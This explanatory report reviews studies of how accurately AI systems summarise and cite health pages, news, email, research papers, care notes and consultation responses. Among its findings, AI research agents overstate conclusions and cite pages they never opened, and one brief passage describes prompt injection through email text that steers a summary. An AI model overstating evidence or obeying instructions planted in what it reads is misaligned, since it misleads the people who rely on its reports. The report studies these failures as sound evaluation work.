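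Agnoli and colleagues, by contrast, found that the pages cited in health overviews did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria, such as whether a qualified person or institution was responsible for the page and whether it disclosed its funding. The overviews relied more on commercial sites such as WebMD and less on the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

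Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality had little to do with whether it supported the AI's claim. A citation to a respected website is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Google also cannot eliminate unsupported claims just by choosing better websites, because the AI can still add to or distort what is on them.

The links also change from day to day. When the same search produced an overview on different days, the wording was identical in 0.06% of comparisons and the set of links in 0.24%. Some of this change is desirable, because trending topics attract new articles. But someone who wants to check yesterday's answer may find a different one today, with different sources.

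### News answers in 2025

Journalists can judge whether an error matters, which is hard to do with five labels. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

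The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions. Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Sourcing problems included missing or invented links and links to pages that did not support the answer. Journalists also found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers.

These percentages count whole answers, so they shouldn't be compared with the 11% of claims in AI Overviews that were unsupported. Counted by whole answer, 58% of those overviews had at least one unsupported claim, though a journalist might have considered many of those claims minor.

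Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem. Significant sourcing issues appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of 18% for the other three assistants, and 42% of its answers contained no link to a specific page. The wording of the questions may have made this worse, because broadcasters began each one by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. People who ask about the news without making that request might see fewer of these false attributions.

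#### A real link that does not support the claim

LRT, the Lithuanian public broadcaster, asked Gemini how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. According to the answer, the tariffs on Canada and Mexico were "on certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". The answer cited a White House page.

The White House page gives fentanyl as the reason for the tariffs, which were meant to punish the two countries for failing to act against trafficking, not to tax goods containing fentanyl. A quick check would probably find nothing wrong, because the link works, the White House is an authoritative source on its own tariffs, and the page is about the right subject and contains the word "fentanyl".

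To catch the error, the reader has to find the relevant sentence and compare its meaning with the claim. Xu and colleagues would class this claim as "incorrect" in their audit. A reader who only glanced at the address or looked for matching words would become more confident in a false statement.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but do not support it. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that listed nine links but used only three. The others included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012. A long list of sources is therefore weak evidence that an answer is well supported, and it makes the useful pages harder to find.

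#### Changes since the first round

The BBC had run a smaller study with answers from December 2024, in which 51% of 362 answers had a significant issue. In the 2025 round, 37% of the 237 answers in the BBC's own set did. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The first round mostly used paid or business versions of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the figures may understate the improvement. The methods also differed slightly in other ways.

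The share of Copilot's answers to the BBC with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. Across all four assistants, the share of answers with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%.

These results all come from older systems. In the study, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default, and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. When the EBU called for rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures, which suggests no new round had been published by then.

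Chatbots did better in a newer test of a different skill, reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). The test used questions that the US broadcaster NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did less well. The test did not measure whether citations supported each claim, but it shows that a chatbot can sometimes protect people from misleading raw evidence that a search engine would have returned.

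### Whether a good citation goes with a correct answer

Agnoli and colleagues could test this because physicians had written a marking scheme for every HealthBench question, listing what a good answer should contain and which errors it should avoid. An AI model, GPT-4.1, marked the overviews against these lists. On earlier examples that physicians had also marked, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

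The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The share of an overview's statements that had support was almost unrelated to its combined score (the correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% and those with citations 39.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Errors by the two AI models could have hidden a modest relationship between support and accuracy, because random mistakes in measuring either one push a correlation towards zero. Among shorter questions, there was a weak correlation of 0.06. But the comparison between overviews with and without citations does not depend on the model that judged support, and it shows no sign that citations made answers better.

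One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained. The parent could have discovered this by checking the links, but not whether the instruction was good medical advice.

The study does not show which of several possible reasons explains why support and accuracy were unrelated. Some web pages may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus. Google's model may also answer mostly from what it learned in training, or the system may write an answer first and then look for pages that seem to fit. In that last case, the link would not show where the claim came from, even when the page agreed with it.

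About 9% of the overviews cited no sources, which left readers with nothing to check. This was more common for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). The gap was smaller among short questions, at 7.5% and 4.3%. However, when a question described a possible emergency, 94.9% of overviews referred the person to care with appropriate urgency.

For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews contained such a claim. A citation gives little protection if the cited page contains the same mistake. Planted web pages can also become cited sources. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept, and eight of ten AI search services cited it within a week. Readers who open a cited source therefore still need to check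 whether it is reliable.

Most of the accuracy points the health overviews lost were for missing content, which a reader would not discover by checking each claim. Only 11% were for incorrect statements.

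## Email and news alerts read through summaries

A person can check an email summary without a citation, because the original is already in their inbox. Private email is much harder for outsiders to study than web search, because they can't collect other people's mail the way they collected AI Overviews. Most of the evidence on email therefore concerns how much people read rather than how accurate the summaries are.

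### What inbox assistants show first

Other email programs have features like Gmail's automatic thread summaries. In Microsoft Outlook, the AI assistant Copilot can summarise a thread, pick out emails that need a response, answer questions about what emails contain and draft replies (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*). Apple's Mail app moves messages that it classes as urgent to the top of the inbox and can summarise long emails, according to a guide to the iPhone 16 from the phone company AT&T. Apple devices also have a mode that shows only notifications that might need immediate attention. Apple's example is a text about an early pick-up from daycare.

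Sorting messages carries a different risk from summarising them. Someone who reads a poor summary still knows that the thread exists and can open it. If the AI leaves an important message off the urgent list, the person may not see it until the next day, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. But a good list will help someone with 150 unread emails find an urgent message sooner than working down from the top.

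An email can also contain instructions that steer the AI's summary of it. This weakness is called prompt injection, and Willison (2024) suspected that Apple's system had it.

### The Copilot experiment

The best evidence on how an assistant changes people's use of email comes from an experiment by Microsoft. When Microsoft launched Copilot in late 2023, it let each firm buy at most 300 licences. Firms that joined the experiment recruited at least two workers for every licence they had to give away, and chose the recipients at random. Microsoft then compared workers with and without Copilot for up to six months. Those who had it could use it as much or as little as they liked. Microsoft's software logged when each worker opened or replied to an email, but the researchers never saw the contents.

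The team published the results in two 2025 papers. In the January paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, workers without Copilot spent 2.8 hours a week reading email, and workers with access spent 12 minutes (7%) less. They opened about nine fewer emails a week and spent a few seconds less on each one they opened. Nine emails at roughly a minute each would account for most of the 12 minutes, so the saving came mainly from opening fewer emails, unless the unopened ones were unusually short. The May paper reports a saving of 1.3 hours a week for everyone given access and 3.6 hours for regular users.

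| | January paper | May paper |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and workers | 56 firms, over 6,000 workers | 66 firms, 7,137 workers |
| What counts as email time | Minutes spent reading emails | Whole Outlook sessions, including short gaps between emails |
| Usual email time per week | 2.8 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Change for everyone given access | 12 minutes less | 1.3 hours less |
| Change for regular users | 31 minutes less | 3.6 hours less |
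| Emails opened per week, and change with access | 164, down 9 | 158, down 7 |
| Conversations replied to per week, and change with access | 13.5, down 0.2 | 13.6, down 0.1 |

#### Why the two savings differ

The savings differ mainly because the papers measure email time differently. In the May paper, a session runs from when a worker opens an email until they close the last one before a break of at least 15 minutes. Suppose someone reads one email for a minute at each of 10:00, 10:10 and 10:20, and works on a spreadsheet in between. They spend three minutes reading, but the session lasts 21 minutes. If Copilot's summary lets them skip the 10:10 email, their reading time falls by one minute. But the gap between the remaining emails is now longer than 15 minutes, so they count as two separate one-minute sessions, and total session time falls by 19 minutes.

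A small change in reading can therefore produce a large change in session time. Reading time better reflects how much raw evidence people see, while session time also includes interruptions and some of the time spent writing replies. The workers did benefit from fewer interruptions. Regular users had nearly four more hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, and spent about 50 minutes less on email outside their normal working day.

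The figures of 12 minutes and 1.3 hours are both *intent-to-treat estimates*, which compare everyone the experiment assigned to receive Copilot with everyone it did not, whether or not they used it. Comparing only keen users with everyone else would lose the benefit of random assignment, because keen users may differ from other people. They may be better organised, for example, and would have spent less time on email anyway. Including people who rarely or never used Copilot dilutes the measured effect. About 10% of the workers with access never used it, and half used it in no more than 39% of the weeks.

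The May paper defines regular users as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. To estimate the effect on them, Dillon and colleagues attributed the whole saving of 1.29 hours to the additional regular users that access created. Their results imply that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours). This assumes that access made no difference to people who used Copilot less often. If they also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high for regular users.

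The result depends heavily on who counts as a user. In the first version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues estimated a saving of 3 hours for users and 1.4 hours for everyone given access. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that a newer version counts as users the 80% of workers with access who used Copilot in the second half of the experiment, and puts their saving at about two hours. The article again gives about 1.4 hours for everyone given access, and that estimate is safer to quote because it has hardly changed between versions.

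### What the number of replies can show

Workers with Copilot skipped some emails but still answered almost as many as workers without it. In the January paper, they replied to 13.3 conversations a week, compared with 13.5 for those without access. The drop was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. The May paper, with more workers, found no significant drop. In the January paper, workers with Copilot also replied 18 minutes sooner on average, and Dillon and colleagues conclude that Copilot helps people sort their inboxes and does not make them inattentive.

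The logs in both papers also contain evidence that summaries don't often cause obvious misunderstandings. If they did, colleagues would presumably write back to correct them, and conversations would grow longer. Instead, conversations became very slightly shorter.

None of this shows whether workers missed something in an email. Suppose the manager from the product launch reads only the summary and replies, "Great, see you all on the 20th." The logs record a prompt reply, as they would if the manager had read all 20 emails and knew about the safety test. A faster reply could result from better sorting or from less careful reading.

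Most emails don't lead to a reply. The average worker in the May paper opened 158 emails a week and replied to about 14 conversations of about four emails each. Even if they opened every email in those conversations, those would make up roughly 52 of the 158, or a third. The rest would include announcements, policy changes and messages sent for information. A worker who overlooked a new deadline in one of them would look the same in the logs as one who noted it.

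More reassuringly, regular Copilot users still opened about 136 emails a week, 14% fewer than the usual 158. By comparison, AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by well over a third on the searches where they appeared. Most people evidently used Copilot alongside their email rather than in place of it. One likely reason is that many emails are short, so a summary saves little time. But the experiment ended in 2024, when Copilot was new and workers had to choose to use it. Summaries that appear automatically, as they now do in Gmail, could have a larger effect.

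### Apple's false news alerts

In December 2024 some iPhone users received an alert with the BBC's logo that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurance company UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features, had produced those words by condensing the BBC's notifications. *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) reported that the same feature turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

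The BBC complained that month, but Apple did not respond until January 2025, when it promised an update to clarify which text its AI had written. Other false alerts under the BBC's logo announced that Luke Littler had won a world darts final that had not yet been played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Journalists and readers also found errors in summaries of Sky News and Washington Post headlines.

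Later in January Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was no risk of inaccurate headlines.

In July 2025, Apple restored news summaries in a test version of iOS 26, its iPhone software, without meeting that standard. People who selected them saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." News was the only category with such a warning, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. The alerts now carried the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", as 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look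 like on iOS 26* shows.

9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* said its writer had seen no reports of further trouble a month after the public release of iOS 26. This is only weak evidence that the summaries had improved, because an error becomes a news story only if someone notices it and shares a picture of it. In May 2026 the iPhone's set-up screens still offered news summaries as an optional test feature with the same warning, according to Rafael (2026). The manual for visionOS 27, the latest software for Apple's Vision Pro headset, also describes notification summaries, but it does not show whether Apple changed the news option on iPhones in autumn 2026.

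#### Who seems to have written the alert

When the BBC sends a headline to a phone as a news alert, an AI model on the phone shortens it or combines several alerts into one line. The phone displays this summary beside the BBC's logo, although the BBC did not write it. Before the change in iOS 26, the only sign that the alert had been summarised was a small icon showing an arrow and two lines of text, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*.

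People use a publisher's name to decide whether something needs checking. A reader who trusts the BBC to report an arrest or a death correctly has little reason to open the article, and trusts the AI's summary because it appears under the BBC's logo, even though the BBC didn't write it. When the summary is wrong, the reader may blame the BBC. The BBC has no direct way to catch the error, because each phone generates its own summary and the publisher never sees it. In December 2024, the BBC could not correct a false summary on someone's phone, although it could correct its own articles.

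Apple's newer label shows who wrote the summary but doesn't make it more accurate. To follow the advice to verify, readers have to open the article, which takes only a tap but makes the summary pointless. They see that advice when they turn the feature on, possibly months before they see a false alert.

There is little reason to summarise a single news alert. A headline is already a journalist's summary, and cutting it from a dozen words to five saves perhaps two seconds. The benefit is larger when an app has sent ten alerts in an hour, but then the AI has to combine unrelated stories in a single line. Summarising a thread of 20 emails saves the reader far more time, which better justifies the risk of an error.

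Email summaries can cause the same confusion about authorship, because a summary beneath a colleague's name looks like something the colleague said. If an engineer writes "I can accept the 20th if the safety test passes" and the summary shortens this to "agrees to the 20th", a manager may later hold the engineer to a promise they never made.

### What tests of the summaries have found

Summaries of ordinary emails can be wrong too. One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025) collects several errors that one blogger noticed within a few days. Apple's AI summarised the shipping notice for a used book that cost $4.27 as a $427 order. It also turned receipts for two electric bike rides into three rides and added up the prices wrongly. The blogger could spot these errors because they knew what they had bought. The collection shows what kinds of error occur but not how often, because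 people rarely write blog posts about accurate summaries.

In February 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics published *On-Device Foundational Biases*, a systematic test of Apple's model. The researchers wrote deliberately ambiguous short texts and checked whether the summaries kept the ambiguity. More than 70,000 of the texts mentioned two people with different jobs and used a pronoun that could refer to either. The summary assigned the pronoun to one of the two in 77% of these cases. About two thirds of those assignments followed gender stereotypes, such as making the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he".

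In another 900 texts, about characteristics such as disability, nationality and sexual orientation, the model invented a connection 15% of the time. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes a text that said one of two clients had tested positive but not which one. The summary attributed the result to the gay client. A Google model about a third of the size invented connections in only 6% of cases, so a small model need not make this error as often as Apple's did.

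A summary of this kind is especially hard to question because it gives a definite answer, which hides the fact that the original doesn't identify the client. Someone who reads the original can see that the client isn't identified and ask who it is.

AI Forensics also found a pattern in what the model left out. The researchers wrote 200 invented news stories in four versions that differed only in the main character's ethnicity. The summaries mentioned ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. Each summary could be accurate, and the pattern appears only across many of them, so a reader who checked one against its original could not discover it.

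The researchers designed the texts to provoke mistakes, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday messages, which may contain far fewer ambiguous pronouns. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases if the query is vague* notes that the researchers also ran Apple's model through tools for app developers and did not collect real notifications. The test did not cover Gmail or Outlook, and the Copilot papers did not examine the accuracy of summaries. Customer surveys from companies that sell these assistants can't supply the missing error rates, because people can't report errors they never noticed.

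A good test would take real threads from people who agreed to share them, list what each recipient needed to know, and count how often the summary got it wrong or left it out. It would also have to record whether people opened the thread anyway, because an error in a summary does little harm if the person reads the email straight afterwards.

#### How many missed messages would cancel the saving

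Even without an error rate, the January Copilot paper allows a rough calculation of how much harm the unopened emails could do before the time saved was no longer worth it. Workers with access opened 9.3 fewer emails a week and saved 12.3 minutes of reading. Let r be the chance that an unopened email contained something the worker needed and did not learn in any other way, and let L be the minutes lost when that happens. The worker comes out ahead if

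9.3 × r × L < 12.3,

so r × L has to stay below about 1.3 minutes. If one unopened email in a hundred leads to such a loss, the average loss can be as high as 130 minutes or so before it cancels the saving. If the rate is one in a thousand, the limit is about 22 hours.

The time lost to a missed lunch invitation would fall well within either limit. A manager who books a venue for the wrong week could easily exceed the first, and some of the lost time would be other people's. The calculation leaves out mistakes from emails that workers opened but read too quickly, and the benefit of urgent messages that Copilot helped them notice sooner. An employer could estimate r by asking a random sample of workers to open their skipped emails each Friday and write down anything they wished they had known.

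## Research papers, case notes and public consultations condensed by AI

Doctors choose treatments using research papers, councils allocate care using case notes, and governments adjust policies after asking the public for comments. These documents are often too long or too numerous for the decision-maker to read, so other people have long condensed them, and AI is now taking over part of that work. If a summary is faulty, the consequences fall mainly on people who never see it, whereas a manager who relies on a faulty email summary usually suffers some of the consequences too.

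A summary of such documents can mislead even when every fact in it is true. *Overgeneralisation* means stating a finding more broadly than the original did. *Selective emphasis* means choosing true details, or the words for them, so that they give a different impression from the original. Every summary leaves something out, and Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that how much is left out matters less than whether the reader can still recover what is missing.

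### Research findings stated too broadly

Doctors have long relied on other specialists to read and summarise new studies, for instance in the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch* or on the reference site UpToDate. They can now also use AI. OpenEvidence, which uses AI to summarise medical research, reported in July 2025 that 65,000 US clinicians were joining every month. The service described in *Trial Files* has given doctors AI summaries of clinical trials since 2023, based on the papers' abstracts.

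In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. Most of the summaries were of abstracts, and 600 were of full medical articles. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about particular patients into a claim about a whole category of people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

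One trial tested dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote in its summary that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Changing "was" to "is" turns a result in one group into a claim about patients in general. Without the mention of 26 weeks, a doctor can't tell that the result does not cover years of treatment. Without the mention of a placebo, the doctor may assume that the drug did well against other drugs. Nothing in the authors' conclusion supports the word "safe". But a doctor who opened the paper just to see whether dulaglutide had worked would find that it had, and might not check the rest.

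Three of the newer models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, an increase of 45 percentage points. The increase was never more than 20 points for the Claude models.

Asking for accuracy usually made the summaries worse. When the researchers told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's excess rose from 45 to 60 points and DeepSeek's from 26 to 67. Only the Claude model tested this way improved, with its excess falling from 11 to 4. Users who asked for accuracy would probably have trusted the worse summaries more.

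Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with the summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of an AI summary containing one were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 76% of the AI summaries did, slightly less than twice as many. This comparison left out the Claude models, which had done best on abstracts.

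These figures count changes in wording and do not show how many summaries would mislead a doctor. A broad claim can be justified, and the researchers didn't judge whether the evidence supported each one. In one of their examples, a trial reported that coffee "did not" cause significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and the AI wrote that it "does not". That change would harm few readers. *Generics in science communication*, by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, found that laypeople, scientists and two leading AI models interpret sentences like the AI's differently, and suggests that the models may read them more broadly than their authors intended.

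#### Tests of newer models

Newer models still overstate findings, though some do so much less than others. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven AI systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An AI judge then scored the conclusion against all this evidence, from 1 (not overstated) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The paper counts scores of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

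| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The table covers five of the systems on the largest of four sets of questions. The exact percentages depend on the AI judge, but the differences between systems are large. Claude models were the most careful in the 2025 test, but in this one they overstated about twice as often as the GPT-5.6 models. Condensing one abstract is a different task from drawing conclusions from many documents, so a model's results on one are a poor predictor of its results on the other.

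Following a citation often won't expose this kind of error. One AI report favoured an image-generation method over the one behind Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. It cited a paper in which human judges had preferred the favoured method's pictures. But in a table in the same paper, that method scored lower than a version of Stable Diffusion on another test. A reader who found the human ratings would think the claim confirmed. The AI may not have read the whole paper, since GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

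*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries of news, research, legal and other texts with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and type of text. Human summaries scored better for how much they conveyed and how faithful they were, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored better for coherence. People have less reason to suspect that something is missing when a summary reads smoothly.

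Other tests favour AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything, though they left information out. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that experts in one study preferred literature summaries by OpenScholar, an AI system built for research, to those by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers.

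#### The comparison with headache specialists

A doctor with no time to read the papers often has to choose between an AI summary and a specialist's. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Ten specialists each wrote a short answer to a different clinical question, and three AI models answered the same ten questions. Each specialist then rated all four answers to each of five questions that other specialists had written about, without knowing which answers came from AI.

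They preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance, and correctly identified it in 32. The specialists' answers scored higher than GPT-4o's on every measure, but not significantly higher than Claude Sonnet's on any. The specialists and Claude Sonnet averaged 9.14 and 9.12 out of 10 for correctness, and 8.14 and 7.34 for usefulness. A study of this size could easily fail to confirm the gap in usefulness even if it were real.

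The specialists valued judgement that went beyond reporting results, such as a warning that it was too early to draw a conclusion, and complained of text that stayed too close to the abstracts. One specialist thought GPT-4o's answer to a question was perhaps more useful than the human one because it included dose ranges. The researchers had the AI system retrieve only abstracts, which may explain some of its weakness. The answers also date from early 2025.

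### Researchers who go back to the papers

Some professionals check AI output against the original papers. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026) interviewed 13 people in Switzerland who work with evidence from animal experiments, including drug researchers, animal welfare officers and regulators. The interviewees' decisions affect which experiments go ahead and which treatments might later reach patients.

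Most interviewees used AI for some of their reading or searching. One drug company researcher had replaced most manual searching with AI tools, while a professor who preferred to read papers closely refused to let AI extract information from them. Several had found invented publications, wrong citations or inaccurate summaries, so they checked AI output against the original papers or other tools, which took up some of the time AI had saved. An animal welfare officer found so many invented sources that they stopped using AI to find papers. The interviews don't show how many hours people gained or lost overall.

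A regulator said AI now wrote search terms in seconds or minutes, but reading the papers still took the most time. Many interviewees found the methods section the most useful part of a paper, and one called it "the meat of what people have actually done". They looked there for the species, the dose and the number of animals. Some papers leave these details out, and a summary may drop them even when the paper includes them.

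One researcher said they would test a new evidence tool by opening two to four studies, comparing them with the tool's output, and trusting the tool if everything matched. This check is quick but catches only frequent errors. If a tool misreports a share e of studies, the chance that four randomly chosen studies all match is (1 − e)⁴. A tool that misreports 10% of studies would therefore pass a four-study check about 66% of the time.

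The same researcher pointed out that it is much harder to tell whether a tool has missed relevant studies, so several people planned to compare its results with an ordinary search of PubMed, the main database of medical papers. The drug company researcher worried that AI might consistently make animal results look more relevant to humans than they are. Checking sources one at a time may not reveal this bias, because each source may seem to match the AI's summary, and only someone with expertise would notice that the overall picture is too hopeful.

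### Case notes that change with the patient's gender

Social workers in England write notes about the older people they assess, and care managers use these notes to decide how much help someone gets and how soon. The records can span decades, so reading everything is impractical, and people have come to avoidable harm because staff didn't know about important details in the files. Some councils now use AI to summarise the notes. A good summary could alert a care manager to these details, but the manager then depends on what the AI includes.

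In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested whether AI summaries describe the same needs differently for women and men. Rickman used AI to make gender-swapped copies of a London council's notes about 617 older people, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith", for example, and leaving everything else the same. Rickman left out cases in which gender changed the situation itself, such as a history of mastectomy. Four AI models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

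Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma used about 5% more terms for physical health and 8% more for mental health when summarising men. These average differences are modest, though some of the individual differences could matter to a care manager.

| Gemma's summary of the man | Gemma's summary of the woman, from the same notes |
|---|---|
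| After a fall, the hospital treated him for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 | She went to hospital after a fall and had "subsequent health complications" |
| He lives alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package | She lives alone and is independent "despite her limitations" |
| He is unable to access the community | She is able to manage her daily activities despite mobility and memory problems |

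Rickman also searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one. The gender difference therefore came mainly from the models omitting women's problems rather than inventing men's.

#### Why one summary cannot reveal the difference

A care manager who reads only the woman's summary sees a plausible account of an older woman who went to hospital. The manager could find the missing chest infection by comparing the summary with her notes, and then add it back. But the manager would have no reason to suspect that her gender had anything to do with the omission, because nobody has produced the summary she would have received as a man.

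Suppose a biased model leaves a certain diagnosis out of 50% of women's summaries and 40% of men's. The diagnosis is then only 1.25 times as likely to be missing from one woman's summary as it would be if the model treated her like a man, so one case is very weak evidence of bias. Chance also affects what a model includes each time it runs, so any single pair in the table could be a coincidence. The evidence of bias is in the totals, as it was for the ethnicity pattern that AI Forensics found in Apple's summaries.

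A council or software supplier can find such a pattern by running both versions of many notes through the model before staff start using it. Rickman has published the code for this. The Llama 3 result suggests that choosing a different model may avoid the problem, although other researchers have found gender bias in Llama 3 on other tasks.

Rickman did not test whether care managers would offer the woman less help, and an in-person visit might correct a misleading first impression. Llama 3 and Gemma date from 2024, and the notes were at most 500 words long, much shorter than a full care record.

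People also change the emphasis when they condense a document. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary that discusses Rickman's study, describes Gemma as softening women's problems into emotional sensitivity and anxiety. In Rickman's results, however, Gemma used more mental health terms for men. BART, an older model from Meta, was the one that used "emotional" more often for women. Few readers of a commentary will open the original article and discover this.

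### Public consultations reduced to themes

The UK government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or contractors read a sample to draw up a list of themes, then read every response, recorded which themes it contained, and counted how often each theme came up. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government web page, puts the cost at about £20 million a year.

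A minister was therefore unlikely to read most of the letters even before AI. But someone in the process had read each one and could tell a colleague about any that didn't fit the list. If AI does the sorting and officials check only some of the results, most of the letters may never be read by a person.

#### How Consult sorts responses

Consult is an AI tool from the Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government. It first proposes a list of common themes from all the available responses to each question. Officials can add, merge, split or remove themes. A language model then assigns one or more themes to each response, and officials can correct its choices. A dashboard shows how often each theme appeared and lets policymakers open the original responses. According to *Consult*, an official record by the UK's technology department (DSIT), the tool makes no policy decisions.

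Unlike the old method, Consult can draw themes from all the responses instead of a sample. Officials who used it thought it made them less likely to find only what they expected. It also left them more time to think about what the responses meant for policy.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe the first use of the AI tool Consult on a live consultation, which was about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers in Scotland. Scottish Government staff checked all of the roughly 2,000 responses themselves, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). A larger test followed on a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation about changes to disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 reviewers took part.

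Both tests measured agreement with an *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Let P be the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts, and R the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer decides on A, B and C, then precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

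| | Cosmetic procedures | Disability benefits, main round |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in which reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| Average F1 score | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| Median time to check an answer | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Answers that reviewers marked as containing something outside the list | 14% | 4.5% |

Reviewers spent about 20 seconds per answer, but many answers were only a few dozen words long, and longer ones got more time. Even at 19 seconds each, checking the 70,738 answers in the main DWP round once would take more than 370 hours.

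#### Whether Consult agrees with people as well as they agree with each other

In the DWP test, pairs of reviewers also checked 17,000 answers independently. Paired reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of the answers, with an F1 score of 0.710. Both figures were higher when Consult was compared with a single reviewer. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

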